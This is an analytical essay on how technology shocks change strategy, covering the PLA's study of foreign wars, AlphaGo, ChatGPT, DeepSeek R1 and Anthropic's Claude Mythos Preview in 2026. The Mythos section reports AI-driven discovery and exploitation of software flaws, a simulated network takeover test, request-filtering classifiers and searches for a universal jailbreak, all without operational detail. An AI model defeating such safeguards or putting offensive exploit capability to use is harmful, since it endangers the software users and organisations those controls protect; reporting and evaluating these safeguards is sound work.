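Chinese military analysts could be much more candid about Iraq's defeat than about the PLA's own last major war, the costly invasion of Vietnam in 1979. An army can examine a foreign defeat without blaming its own leaders. NBR, an American research institute that studies Asia, noted in 2011 that Chinese military analysts had published no critical analysis of the Vietnam invasion. Soviet officers had a similar problem while Stalin lived, because they could not examine the disaster of 1941 without blaming their own leaders.

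The PLA also had little recent combat experience of its own to compare with what it saw in the Gulf. *Other People's Wars* (Alderman and Narus, 2011) describes it as an army that has not fought a major war since 1979 and studies foreign conflicts around the world. The book adds that the lessons the PLA chooses not to explore may be as revealing as those it does.

The war was also a more convincing test than the sinking of the Ostfriesland, because the Iraqis were shooting back. The Maoist belief that China could win by drawing an invader into its vast territory had been losing support since 1980, so the reformers did not have to begin by arguing against it.

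Watching a foreign war did not always lead China to change its strategy, however. Fravel lists ten conventional wars between 1950 and 2003 that involved a great power or a client using its equipment. By his account, three of them (Korea, the Middle East in 1973 and the Gulf) helped to bring about major changes in Chinese strategy, and two more (Kosovo and Iraq) led to a minor one. The other five did not lead to a new guideline. Since China fought in Korea, it made a major change after only two of the nine wars it watched.

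Onlookers can also misjudge why one side won. Jiang attributed the result partly to the collapse of Iraqi morale, which new Chinese weapons would not have prevented. The PLA also could not simply copy the Americans. Its air force would not be able to control the sky over Taiwan for many years, so China relied on ballistic missiles for much of its precision attack. Lai identifies the later anti-ship missiles, which threaten American carriers, as the "assassin's maces" that Zhang Wannian had asked for.

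The PLA still learns from other countries' wars. StrategyPage reported in April 2026 that the PLA was studying the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Since AlphaGo, PLA writers have treated AI as the next shift in how wars are fought.

### From doctrine to usable forces

The Gulf War had little to do with China's most conspicuous purchase of the period, the Su-27 fighter. After the Tiananmen killings, Washington suspended a programme to improve the electronics of China's best fighter, and Moscow was willing to sell something better. Before the war, Liu had already sent a delegation to explore a deal. The guideline more plausibly explains the changes in training and organisation than it does this purchase.

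The General Staff issued a new training programme in December 1995 and another in 2001. In 1998 the PLA created a department to improve the design and purchase of weapons. In January 1999, six years after Jiang's speech, the commission issued new operations regulations, the nearest Chinese equivalent of field manuals. These centred on joint operations. Two rounds of cuts, in 1997 and 2003, removed 700,000 troops. The ground forces shrank by 19 per cent and the navy and air force by 11 per cent each, and many army divisions became smaller brigades.

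Joint command was much harder, because it required the ground forces to give up some of their authority. The commanders of the navy and air force did not get automatic seats on the Central Military Commission until 2004. That year the PLA began drafting another set of regulations, which it never issued. In December 2013 Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, said that the PLA had explored joint command but that "problems have not been fundamentally resolved".

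The reforms Xi Jinping announced in November 2015 replaced seven military regions with five theatre commands designed for joint operations, and gave the ground forces their own headquarters, like the other services. China had useful parts of the new force well before then, including modern fighters and accurate missiles. But it took almost 23 years after the 1993 guideline to announce a command structure suited to the way of fighting the guideline called for, and the PLA has not yet tried that structure in a major war.

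## AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek: three AI shocks before 2026

In the spring of 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. China's People's Liberation Army, which had modernised by studying other countries' wars, began to study the match. Sixteen months later China published a plan to lead the world in AI. ChatGPT upset Google's plans in the winter of 2022, and in January 2025 R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, alarmed American investors and politicians. Google's strategy changed more clearly than Beijing's or Washington's. The two governments mostly used the demonstrations to speed up or defend policies they already had.

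### From a Go match to a national plan

Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. In 2014, according to Quartz, people still expected machines to need another decade to master it. AlphaGo used one neural network to select promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself.

The best-known evidence that the match changed Chinese policy comes from two professors who advised on the 2017 plan. They described AlphaGo to The New York Times as a "Sputnik moment", and *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) repeats their account that officials immediately began to reconsider their approach to AI. The advisers were close to the drafting, so their account deserves some weight. But it may overstate the match's role, because the newspaper published it only after the plan had come out and a famous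 defeat makes a better story than routine ministry planning.

The order of events suggests a smaller role for the match:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | "Made in China 2025" promotes robotics and intelligent manufacturing |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year plan for the AI industry |
| Summer 2016 | China names 15 technology "megaprojects" for 2030, none of them devoted to AI as a whole |
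| 1 September 2016 | Experts meet to draft an AI strategy for 2030 |
| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | China adds AI as a sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, China's best player |
| July 2017 | China publishes its national AI plan |

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, treats the Ke Jie match as the Sputnik moment. But the government finished the plan only about six weeks after the match, which was too late to have started it. The authorities also banned live broadcasts of the match. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, suggests that they were sensitive about Google, which had left the Chinese market in 2010 after disputes over censorship and spying.

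The American reports of October 2016 are a more serious rival explanation, but China had chosen its deadline and main research topics before they came out. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) records that the science ministry had already commissioned the Chinese Academy of Engineering to write a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. The experts who met on 1 September discussed AI based on big data, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, human-machine hybrids and unmanned systems. The final plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), contains nearly the same list. The American reports may have influenced other parts of the plan, since Chinese officials followed American AI policy closely and some analysts saw similarities between the two.

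China's earlier industrial plans explain more of its AI strategy than AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol does. Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, had been calling for a state-backed "China Brain" project since 2015. He and the head of the speech-recognition firm iFlytek lobbied for a national AI strategy at the legislative session of March 2016, which overlapped with the match. *"弱人工智能+"时代来了* (2016) ("The age of 'weak AI plus' has arrived"), a Chinese journal article, reported that spring that government departments were hurrying to complete the three-year industry plan. They could hardly have begun and nearly finished the plan in the few weeks since Lee's defeat.

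The closest thing to an internal document is an article by Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist who promoted the engineering academy's proposal for what he called "AI 2.0". In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) says that AlphaGo shocked the media and drew a new wave of attention to the field, but he gives more weight to the spread of sensors and mobile internet, the growth of data, and demand from cities and factories. The national plan's opening statement of its reasons cites competition from other developed countries, slower economic growth and an ageing population, and does not mention AlphaGo.

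China's science ministry had its own reasons to want the national AI plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo et al., 2017) describes the ministry as losing influence and attaching AI to almost every programme it ran. Creemers calls the plan a legacy of central planning, "not a moonshot", because it had many loosely related goals and few instructions for reaching them.

China would probably have adopted a national AI plan without AlphaGo, though perhaps later and with less money. Ding notes that earlier government support for AI lacked substantial funding and was not a top priority, but both changed between 2016 and 2017. The match is a plausible reason for the change. But China did not give AI its own megaproject until eleven months after Lee Sedol's defeat, which does not suggest that the match caused panic in Beijing.

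### "Not by a war but by a game"

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentised" warfare for a future stage in which AI will matter as much as information technology does now. Kania argues that their thinking about it was influenced "not by a war but by a game". In April 2016, officers and scholars from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission held a workshop on what AlphaGo's match meant for command. One Chinese commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. Some writers imagined a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for humans to make decisions.

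The comparison between Go and war is weaker than it looks. Both Go players see the whole board and neither can break the rules, whereas a commander has to guess where the enemy is and what he will do. AlphaGo could also practise by playing itself millions of times. Kania (2017) points out in *Battlefield Singularity* that the PLA might struggle to collect suitable data on its own and its opponents' forces. Its lack of recent combat experience made this harder.

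The idea also predated the match. In January 2016, six weeks before Lee Sedol played AlphaGo, the PLA's newspaper ran an article announcing the start of an intelligentised military revolution. Chinese analysts had been following the Pentagon's Third Offset, a programme announced in 2014 to regain a military lead through AI and robotics, and Ding says that the PLA raised its investment in AI in response. They had also studied Deep Green, an American project of the 2000s that tried to predict how a battle would develop so that commanders could compare their options. AlphaGo gave these analysts a vivid example of a machine doing something that looked like strategy.

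Even so, doctrine changed slowly. Kania found no formal PLA AI strategy in late 2017 and judged that the army was still speculating and experimenting. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, sees a decisive turn in the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University that treats intelligentised warfare as the main form of future conflict. A textbook carries more weight than a seminar but commits the army to less than a strategic guideline. War on the Rocks describes continuing debate among Chinese officers and an army that reveals little about its intentions. Fravel's theory, which ties major changes in Chinese strategy to real wars, would predict this caution.

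### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It used the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had invented in 2017. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but let few outsiders try it because such models often state falsehoods, which could embarrass a company that people trust for facts. ChatGPT showed that huge numbers of people would use a chatbot despite its mistakes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* notes that ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI and its backer Microsoft.

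Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red". 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, summarising The New York Times, describes how chief executive Sundar Pichai disrupted the work of many groups and moved staff to new AI products in time for a conference expected in May. An internal memo reported by Fortune (2023) told one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Because it names ChatGPT, the memo is better evidence of a demonstration's effect on strategy than is usually available for a private company.

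Google also gave its teams months to add generative AI, which produces text or images on request, to every major service with more than a billion users. It announced a chatbot called Bard in February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March. In April Pichai discussed Bard on American television. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) notes how openly he spoke about its weaknesses. A year earlier, Google had kept chatbots from the public because of such weaknesses.

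On 20 April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became head of the combined Google DeepMind, whose first big project was the model family later called Gemini. The merger was the opposite of what DeepMind had wanted. It had spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, which had ended the talks only in 2021.

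Cost may also explain the merger. Training the largest models had become so expensive that one company could hardly fund it at two laboratories, and Google had announced 12,000 job cuts that January. Google might eventually have merged the laboratories for this reason alone. But they had coexisted since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the merger came less than five months after ChatGPT's release, during a campaign that Google's own memo linked to ChatGPT.

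Google had called itself an "AI first" company since 2016, so the shock changed what it did with its research more than how much it valued AI. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that a company presentation proposed to "recalibrate" the risk Google would accept when releasing AI, and to create a faster route through its ethics reviews. The Washington Post later reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff in February to publish papers only after the company had used the results in products. Open publication had helped Google recruit scientists, so this restriction could make recruiting harder. Together with the merger, these changes amount to a change in strategy.

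Horowitz's theory suggested that a developer would change its release policy late, if at all, yet Google changed its policy within months. This is probably because Google was speeding up releases, which a company that sells products to the public finds much easier than holding them back. Shareholders and product managers, who would resist a delay, had good reason to support Bard.

By late 2025 the roles had reversed, and OpenAI was responding to Google. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive sent a memo postponing advertising and several other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT.

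### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model: it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and often checks them and starts again. OpenAI had introduced the first widely known reasoning model, o1, the previous September, but had not published its method and hid most of the steps. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by giving it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarding it for correct ones. It published both the method and the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it.

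By DeepSeek's figures, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a demanding American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 per cent for o1. On graduate-level science questions it scored 71.5 per cent, against 75.7 for o1. DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price for the same amount of text. American officials had hoped that controls on chip exports would keep Chinese developers well behind, but a Chinese company had nearly matched a leading American model about four months after that model's first release.

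The most startling number was a training cost of less than $6 million. It came from a paper of December 2024 about V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. The company had used 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

That sum covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek said in its paper that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, the price of the chips, and the additional training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history.

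Many newspapers misleadingly compared the $5.6 million cost of one training run with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that month that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3's cost was roughly what he would expect given how fast costs were falling across the industry. He was a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, but he was at least comparing the training cost of one model with that of another. DeepSeek's engineers had still done something impressive by making very efficient use of chips that Nvidia had deliberately weakened for the Chinese market.

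On Monday 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) attributes the loss to fears that efficient models would reduce demand for chips. Yet DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month earlier and released R1 a week earlier. The main news that weekend was that DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's American download chart. Investors seem to have reacted to the attention DeepSeek was getting as much as to its technology.

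Investors also changed their minds fairly soon. Cheaper AI could increase the demand for chips if people used much more of it, and reasoning models need a lot of computing power to write out their steps. In July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

### Spending plans that R1 did not change

The project most often mentioned alongside R1 is Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, one day after DeepSeek released R1. The partners could not have arranged such a project in a day, and construction of its first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024.

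The other large companies also kept to their plans. Microsoft had said in early January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. Meta announced up to $65 billion of investment for 2025 three days before Nvidia's fall, and Google's parent company announced about $75 billion a week after it. If R1 had convinced these companies that they needed fewer chips, some of them would probably have cut their budgets. Liu and Widder find that American officials responded similarly, using DeepSeek's efficiency as an argument for building faster.

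### Open models in Beijing, San Francisco and Washington

R1 had a clearer effect on whether companies published their models, and Baidu's response is among the easiest to trace. Robin Li, who leads the company, had long argued that closed models would win. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would open its next main model, Ernie 4.5, and Li told investors that the company had learned from DeepSeek how much openness could help a good model spread. Baidu released the weights that June, as promised.

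OpenAI moved in the same direction but not as far. It had published no weights for a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January 2025, answering questions online about DeepSeek, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that the issue was not the company's highest priority. OpenAI announced a plan for an open-weight model in March, delayed it twice, and released two models called gpt-oss in August.

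DeepSeek's R1 probably led OpenAI to release the weights of gpt-oss. Competition from Meta was also a reason to do so, but Meta had been publishing capable models since 2023, and OpenAI hadn't followed in the year and a half before R1. The change was limited, because OpenAI's business still depended on closed models. Two days after gpt-oss, it released GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights secret.

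The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models, on the grounds that they could become global standards and had geostrategic value. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, before Nvidia's shares fell. American policy was already fairly friendly to open models, and the Biden administration's Commerce Department had advised in July 2024 against restricting them for the time being. DeepSeek's success raised the prospect that the world would build on Chinese models, which led the government to actively encourage open models rather than just tolerate them. The plan offered researchers better access to computing but did not require any developer to publish a model, so on open models it was closer to a statement than to a change of strategy.

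### The same chip as proof of opposite policies

R1 had the least consistent effect on export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800 to stay just within the limits, and a year later the United States banned sales of that chip to China too. In an April 2025 report, a House committee treated DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips as evidence that the controls leaked, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that such controls could hold back Chinese AI.

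Neither conclusion follows easily from R1. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so a model trained on it is weak evidence about the stricter rules that came afterwards. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Engineers on the Chinese website Zhihu, whose posts Liu and Widder studied, celebrated R1 but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's CUDA software.

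The United States then both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. A week before R1 appeared, the Biden administration had issued a broad rule limiting chip sales around the world. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the H800 ban. In May it withdrew the Biden rule. In July it said it would grant the H20 licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, for a 25 per cent share.

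DeepSeek may have contributed to the tightening of export controls in April, since members of Congress had cited R1 in calling for controls on the H20. It cannot explain why the government loosened those controls three months later. Officials connected that decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets, and Nvidia had lobbied hard for it. Both sides used R1 in their arguments, but trade bargaining seems to have decided the policy.

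### China's objection to the "Sputnik moment"

Within days of R1's release, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Like Obama in 2011, he used the comparison to Sputnik to ask for a national effort.

Chinese state media later objected to the label "Sputnik moment". *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, argues that the label casts Chinese technology as a threat and invites confrontation between blocs. The newspaper prefers "DeepSeek Moment" and contrasts the secret military technology of the Cold War with a model that DeepSeek shared with everyone. *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset* (Shao, 2026), a column that Xinhua carried, makes a similar case about Chinese technology in general and compares healthy competition to a track race.

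The objection is partly diplomatic, and Chinese state media had not always been so modest. According to Liu and Widder, Xinhua celebrated R1 in February 2025 as an arrival "out of nowhere" that had put China ahead, with the United States following. Schumer had told much the same story of a race, but from the American side.

People's Daily is right, however, about one important difference: anyone could download R1, whereas the United States could not use the R-7 rocket that had launched Sputnik and had to develop its own. Within ten days of R1's release, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was offering it to its cloud customers.

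## Claude Mythos in April 2026: what was shown and how companies responded

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Unlike DeepSeek, which had let anyone download R1, it gave the model to only about fifty organisations, because Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nine weeks later Anthropic put a successor with similar abilities on general sale, with filters to block dangerous requests. Mythos led Anthropic to change its rules on who gets a new model and when. OpenAI had started a similar access programme in February, and Mythos probably did little more than speed it up. Software makers suddenly had thousands of flaws to fix, and many were still unfixed in November.

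### What Anthropic said the model could do

To break into a computer, an attacker usually needs a flaw in its software and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the machine or do other harm. The most valuable flaws are zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Few people have the skill to find them.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

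The biggest change was in writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. They had not trained it specifically for this and think the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

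Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic published short codes computed from its secret reports. When it releases a report, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that Anthropic had that report in April. Anthropic also hired security professionals, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them.

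Mythos Preview's capabilities surprised even Anthropic. Only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that a draft announcement had leaked through a misconfigured publishing system, which gave people outside the company a little warning.

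Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, its published safety assessment, that the large increase in capabilities had led it to withhold general release. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to combine exploits into complete attacks. Anthropic did not yet have filters that could reliably block such uses.

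### The British evaluation

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It first gave the model "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level exercises. No model had solved an exercise at that level before April 2025.

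These exercises test one skill at a time, so the institute had also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial ones. By late May, according to Anthropic, the institute had reported that the model could complete the attacks on both networks.

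The gap between the two models was much smaller here than in Anthropic's Firefox test. The institute called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, which suggests other developers would have reached the same point fairly soon. Mythos Preview's scores were still rising when it reached the institute's limit on computing, so an attacker who could pay for more computing might do better.

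The institute had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked some common security tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Naval officers had raised a similar objection to the 1921 bombing test on the Ostfriesland, which was anchored and had no crew. The objection is weaker here because, while no navy would send an empty battleship into combat, many real organisations have poorly defended networks.

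### Senator Warner's claim

At a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all" of the government's classified systems in hours rather than weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who leads US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency.

On 23 June, an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, reproduced in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that Mythos had found some vulnerabilities within hours, but said this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports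 that the intelligence agencies were testing their own defences.

By then people on social media were saying that Mythos had "hacked the NSA". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* traces this claim to an article in The Economist that quoted Warner. The Economist writer publicly called the claim false and explained that the agencies had authorised the test, combined Mythos with other tools and run it under specific simulated conditions.

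Security experts had further doubts. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), Jake Williams points out that an attacker must get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there. Adrian Sanabria says he has seen no evidence of Mythos finding significant flaws without an expert to direct it. Anthropic's account of its untrained engineers contradicts him, but Anthropic sells the model. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the government asking it to lift restrictions on the Mythos models, which they called "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their request gave them a reason to play down the danger.

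Warner also had a purpose, since he was arguing for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. The public evidence supports the official's account that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in some classified systems when American agencies used it on them. It does not show that the model took control of almost all of them.

### Giving defenders a head start

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected users first and to the public later or with restrictions. The idea was not new, since OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Anthropic's version, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Access widened over six months:

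| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, after meeting security requirements | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with filters on cybersecurity and biology |
| 9 June | Existing Glasswing partners | Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity filters |
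| 21 August | Business customers using Anthropic's code scanner | Findings and suggested fixes from Mythos 5, but not the model itself |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify | Three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models |

The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. (Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.)

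The partners mostly searched their own code. Anthropic said that it and the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

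Anthropic's figures for open-source software are more complete. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. This was partly because the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publication had barely begun, but there were also too few people to do the work. Maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

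By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629, or about 12 per cent. These totals cover every Claude model, not just Mythos. They also somewhat overstate the backlog, because no outside firm had checked 3,225 of the reports and some of those may be false alarms. But there were also nearly 38,000 possible flaws in the queue at the start of the process, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376, of which they judged 94 per cent to be real.

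A head start is therefore worth much more to Mozilla, which can fix its own browser, than to a volunteer who receives many reports. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck, and the company said it would shift its support toward those tasks. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects.

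The length of the head start depends on how soon Anthropic's competitors have comparable models. In early June, the company expected many of them to have one within six to twelve months. If the specialists who called Mythos "not uniquely good" were right, attackers may not have had to wait that long for a comparable model.

### Fable 5 and the return to general sale

Anthropic describes Fable 5, which went on sale on 9 June, and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, so Fable 5 was not Mythos Preview with filters added. Anthropic considered the new model about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat more capable.

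Separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable 5. Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead if a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. The user is told about the switch, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' data, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

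Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, Anthropic disabled both models because of a US government order and later restored them.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from saying no safeguards were sufficient to a public release in less than three months. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed, and a week later it declared them robust enough. It could probably do so because it had given up on precision. In the June statement it had called for filters that were both strong and precise, but Fable 5's filters were deliberately broad and blocked many harmless questions. Anthropic said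 it had accepted this in order to release the model sooner.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back immediately, although Horowitz's theory suggested this would be one of a developer's last responses to a shock. Anthropic also gave up revenue, which is good evidence of a change in strategy, but the sacrifice lasted only nine weeks. A shortage of computing power may also have made the decision easier. Even in June, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until it had more capacity. A company can also gain attention from having a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

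### OpenAI, software makers and banks

A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI made it available to members of the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, who verify their identity, for example with a photograph of a government ID, and then face fewer obstacles in security work.

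However, OpenAI had launched that programme in February. It had also already classified GPT-5.4 as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* gives this rating as the reason for the model's extra protections. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a source told Axios that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would give it only to a small group of companies, according to *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

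OpenAI was thus following an existing policy, while Anthropic was going beyond its own. Mythos may have affected how quickly and widely OpenAI applied its policy. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and on 7 May it began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber. But it was about to launch stronger models, so it might have done both without Mythos.

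Anthropic's and OpenAI's access rules became more alike over the year. Anthropic at first chose which organisations got access, but by October security professionals could apply for different levels of access, much as they could at OpenAI. Anthropic had promised a verification programme on the day it announced Mythos, so the change was not simply imitation. Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models, responded by joining Glasswing and using a competitor's model on their own software. In the autumn, the leaders of several developers called for slower AI development.

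Software makers changed how they worked. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. Microsoft said the number of its patches would keep growing for some time, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Many Glasswing partners also used Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before releasing it. If companies keep up these checks, they will have changed how they are organised, whereas a large batch of patches may only clear a backlog.

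There is less evidence about banks. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and another Glasswing bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account. Mythos Preview was a useful new tool for that bank, but using it this way does not amount to a change in strategy.

### Who chooses the defenders?

Staged release gave Anthropic unusual power to decide which organisations could protect themselves first. Most of the launch partners were large technology companies that already had good security teams. Fortune (2026) noted that under-resourced state and local agencies run some American water systems and power distribution. Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group had underrepresented power, water and healthcare.

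Unauthorised users outside the chosen group also reached Mythos through an outside contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within the group, not everyone's aims were purely defensive. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that this work could extend to breaking into networks in China and Iran. Depending on one supplier also caused practical problems for customers when Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

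Anthropic replies that an unrestricted release would have helped attackers as well as defenders, and that repairs to common software protect far more people than the partners. Anyone who updates Firefox benefits from Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations that joined in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to such tools.

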